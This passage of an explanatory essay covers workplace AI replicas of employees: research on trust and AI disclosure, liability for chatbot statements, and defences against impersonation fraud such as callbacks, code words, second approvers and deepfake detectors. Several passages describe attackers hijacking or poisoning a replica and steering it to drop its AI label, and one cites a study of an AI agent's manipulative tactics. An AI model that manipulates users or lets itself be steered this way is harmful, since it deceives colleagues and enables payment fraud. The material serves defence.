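Much research points the other way. *LLM or Human?* (2026) and *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) both report 13 experiments by Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann, with more than 3,000 people, in which disclosing the use of AI lowered trust in whoever disclosed it. Trust fell even among people who already suspected AI. In another experiment, 565 people gave identical paintings lower ratings for beauty and meaning when the label said that AI had made them. Because researchers chose who saw which label, these results, unlike the Wade test, show that belief about the source changes the rating.

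This distrust would protect Tom only if he knew he was dealing with AI. In *Blissful (A)Ignorance* (2025), participants judged the sender of a message. Some were told that the sender had written it alone, that a chatbot had written all of it, or that it could be either, and others were told nothing about AI. People rated the sender lower when they knew a chatbot had written the message. Those told nothing formed about as good an impression as those who believed a human wrote it, and even those who knew it could be either were too generous. Studies reviewed in *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship* (2025) found that readers familiar with language models also struggle to recognize AI text without a label.

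Exposing an agent's manipulation also lowers people's opinion of it more than their intention to rely on its advice. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) tested an interface that reveals an AI agent's manipulative tactics. Participants who saw it rated the agent's good intentions at 3.51 on average, against 5.02 for those who didn't, a gap of 0.84 standard deviations. Their intention to rely on the agent's advice was 0.52 standard deviations lower.

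People are similarly split over the doubles of executives and teachers. Lou Shipley, who teaches more than 500 students a year at Harvard Business School, offered them meetings with his AI double, but they insisted on meeting him, The Straits Times reports. Yet Lenny Rachitsky, a podcaster who writes about product management, has a double that holds about 100 conversations a day. People seem to refuse a double when they want the relationship but accept one when they only want an answer, as Tom does about an invoice. Schilke and Reimann also found that people who like AI penalize it less, and those are probably the colleagues who use replicas most.

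### Who answers for a replica's promises?

In November 2022, Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that a passenger could buy a ticket at the normal price and claim the discount within 90 days. The airline's policy, on another page of the same site, did not allow claims after travel, and Air Canada refused to pay.

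Moffatt took the airline to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its chatbot. In February 2024 the tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, called this "a remarkable submission" because it in effect treated the chatbot as a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. He found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to keep the chatbot accurate, and that a customer had no reason to know that one part of a website was more reliable than another. Air Canada had to pay about C$812, including interest and fees.

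The ruling doesn't bind other courts, but its reasoning fits replicas well. If Ruth's replica told a supplier that a contract would continue, the supplier could make a stronger version of Moffatt's argument, because the promise came in the name of someone with the power to make it. Most US states have also adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, under which software can form a contract even if no person reviewed what it did. A company that doesn't want its replicas to make promises should therefore tell outsiders so, and preferably keep the replicas away from them.

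Because Moffatt's case involved an error rather than an attack, a closer comparison for a hijacked replica is a US dispute between two car dealers, Beau Townsend Ford and Don Hinds Ford. A hacker got into the email account of a Beau Townsend manager and told Don Hinds to send about $736,000 for 20 vehicles to a different bank account. Don Hinds did so, and Beau Townsend never got paid. In 2018 a federal appeals court sent the case back for a trial on which dealer had been less careful. By that logic, the loss could fall on a company that left its replica open to hijackers, or on a customer who changed a supplier's bank details without calling to check.

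Wiles recommends that every agent inside a company have a named human owner who is responsible for what it does wrong. The modeled employee is often a bad choice. Ruth should own the replica only if she can see its answers, correct them and switch it off. Otherwise she takes the blame for statements she could not control, which is the danger Qian and Yu describe for former employees. *Work Agents* adds that an analysis passed from one agent to another should keep a record of its assumptions and the authority behind it. Delegation tokens can carry part of that record.

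### What a label can do

The best argument for labelling replicas comes from research on news. In *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026), 40 people read news articles with no disclosure of AI use, a one-line disclosure or a detailed one. Both kinds of disclosure led readers to check sources more often, but only the detailed one lowered their trust. A label that made colleagues check a replica more often without trusting it less would be close to ideal. However, the study is small, and looking up a news source is easier than interrupting a colleague to check.

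A label works best if the company's chat system adds it to everything a replica's account sends. Letting the model introduce itself is less reliable, because an attacker who can steer the model can make it skip the introduction. The same label belongs in the logs. In one survey, more than two-thirds of respondents could not identify which actions AI agents had taken, according to ITPro's *Over two-thirds of workers can’t identify actions taken by AI agents*.

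Labelling replicas may even make colleagues less careful. Once they know that replicas are always labelled, they may assume that a person wrote any message without a label, and a criminal writing from outside will not add one.

### Calling back, code words and a second approver

An out-of-band check works because the criminal would have to control a different channel from the one used to make contact. Tom ignores the phone number in the message, looks Ruth up in the company directory and calls her. Even if the criminal can imitate Ruth's voice perfectly, Tom's call goes to the real Ruth. In the New York case, an employee who called the law firm's switchboard instead of the number in the email would have reached a real lawyer who had never heard of the deal.

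Replicas create a new way for this check to fail. If Tom messages Ruth in the company chat to confirm the request, her replica may reply. The same could happen on the phone if the company has given the replica her voice and lets it take her calls. A human has to answer the check, so each employee needs at least one channel that replicas cannot use.

Colleagues can also check identity with a code word, which relies on a shared secret instead of a second channel. The Ferrari executive improvised one by asking for the title of a book, but a replica might find that kind of answer in old messages or a meeting transcript. Two colleagues who want a code word should agree on it face to face and never type it. They also need to decide who says it first. Otherwise, an impostor could call one of them, ask for the word "to be safe", and then use it to fool the other. A callback is usually the better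 choice because it doesn't reveal a secret.

Requiring two people to approve a payment helps to the extent that the second one thinks independently. Suppose a fraud deceives any one approver 10% of the time. If the two judge it separately, it gets past both 1% of the time. If the second approver simply accepts the first one's word in half of all cases and judges independently in the rest, the figure is

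0.10 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.10) = 0.055

or 5.5%, so most of the benefit has gone. The managers in Wiles's experiment who sent documents to someone else for another look suggest how this happens, since each reviewer can assume that the other one did the work. Both approvers might also ask the same replica whether the supplier is genuine. The second approver should therefore check something outside the conversation, such as whether the contractor delivered the work or whether the bank account matches earlier payments. A replica's approval should never count as one of the two.

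### Does training help?

Companies spend heavily on teaching staff to recognize phishing, but the results of large trials have been disappointing. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho et al., 2025) describes a trial in which more than 19,500 employees of UC San Diego Health were sent ten simulated phishing campaigns over eight months. Employees who received training after clicking had a failure rate on later tests less than two percentage points below that of untrained employees. Many closed the training page almost immediately.

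The content of the email mattered far more. Fewer than 2% of recipients clicked on a request to update their Outlook password, while about 31% clicked on a supposed change to the vacation policy. A replica with information about recent staff disputes would be good at choosing such subjects.

Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun (2022), in *Phishing in Organizations*, followed more than 14,000 employees of one company for 15 months. Showing a training page to people who clicked on a phishing email did not make them more careful, and may even have made them more likely to click. A button for reporting suspicious emails worked better, because enough employees used it quickly enough to warn the company about new campaigns.

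These trials measured clicks on links, so they don't show whether training helps people handle a request from a replica. But teaching accountants to notice when a colleague's tone is slightly wrong doesn't seem worth the effort, since Zapier's staff scored 59% even when they were trying. Practicing one procedure, such as calling back before changing any bank details, is easier. A company could also add a button to every replica's answers, labeled "Ruth wouldn't say this" for Ruth's replica, that sends the answer to Ruth and the security team. Andersson and Elmqvist want colleagues to have an easy way to raise doubts with the real person because it helps them trust each other. The button would provide that and also collect early signs of poisoning.

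### Deepfake detectors and the base rate

Software that spots synthetic voices does better than people do, but fake calls are rare, and this ruins most of its alarms. Suppose that 1 call in 10,000 is fake, and that a detector catches 95% of fakes and wrongly flags 2% of real calls. The chance that a flagged call is fake is

(0.95 × 0.0001) / (0.95 × 0.0001 + 0.02 × 0.9999) ≈ 0.0047

If one call in 10,000 is fake and a detector wrongly flags 2% of real calls, then among 10,000 calls it will probably catch the fake but also flag about 200 real ones, so only about 1 alarm in 200 will be right. For half of the alarms to be right, the detector could wrongly flag only about 1 real call in 10,000. The detector assumed here is already slightly better than the one in Müller and Choong's listening game.

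The alarms are still useful. If calling back takes three minutes, following up every alarm would take about ten hours of work for each fake caught, and the wages for those hours are small next to what Arup lost. But people who have followed up 150 false alarms stop checking.

More of the detector's alarms would be right if the company ran it only on risky calls. If 1 in 100 calls asking for an urgent payment is fake, the detector would flag about three calls in every 100, and about one in three alarms would be right. But a company that can pick out these calls could also call back on all of them. That would take five hours of work per 100 calls and would also catch the 5% of fakes that the detector misses.

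Detectors also tend to be less accurate in practice than in the laboratory. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (2025) tested published detectors on fakes that had circulated on social media and found that they performed far worse than on the older collections researchers normally use. Compressed phone audio and background noise make fakes harder to detect.

If a company gives its replicas voices, a perfect detector of synthetic speech would flag every call they make, whether or not the replica has been hijacked. So a flag can't show an employee whether the colleague a replica represents agreed to a payment.

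### What survives a perfect imitation

If a criminal has a copy of Ruth that nobody can distinguish from her by voice, style or knowledge of her files, only checks that don't rely on those traits still work.

| Check | Outsider with a perfect copy of Ruth | Ruth's own replica, hijacked |
|---|---|---|
| Judging the voice, face or style | Fails | Fails |
| AI label | The criminal leaves it off | Accurate, but no help |
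| Deepfake detector | Finds nothing, if the copy is perfect | Useless for text; flags all speech |
| Question about something private | Works only if no file or recording contains the answer | Same |
| Code word agreed in person | Works until someone reveals it | Works if the replica has never had it |
| Call to Ruth on a listed number | Works | Works if Ruth answers, and not the replica |
| Second approver who examines the payment | Works | Works if that person doesn't rely on the replica |
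| Spending limit on the replica's account | Doesn't apply | Caps the loss |

A call to Ruth confirms that she wants the payment, but she may be wrong to want it. At Fideuram, a call to Molesini would have confirmed the transfers, because the criminals had deceived him too. The second approver is there to catch such a request. Both checks take time, and a fraudster will try to rush people by claiming a deadline, so a company has to promise staff that nobody will punish them for holding up a real request from the chief executive.

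If Ruth has resigned, Tom can't call her, and she no longer has the authority to decide anyway. Her replica's answers should then count as old notes. Tom needs to get any decision from whoever has taken over her job.
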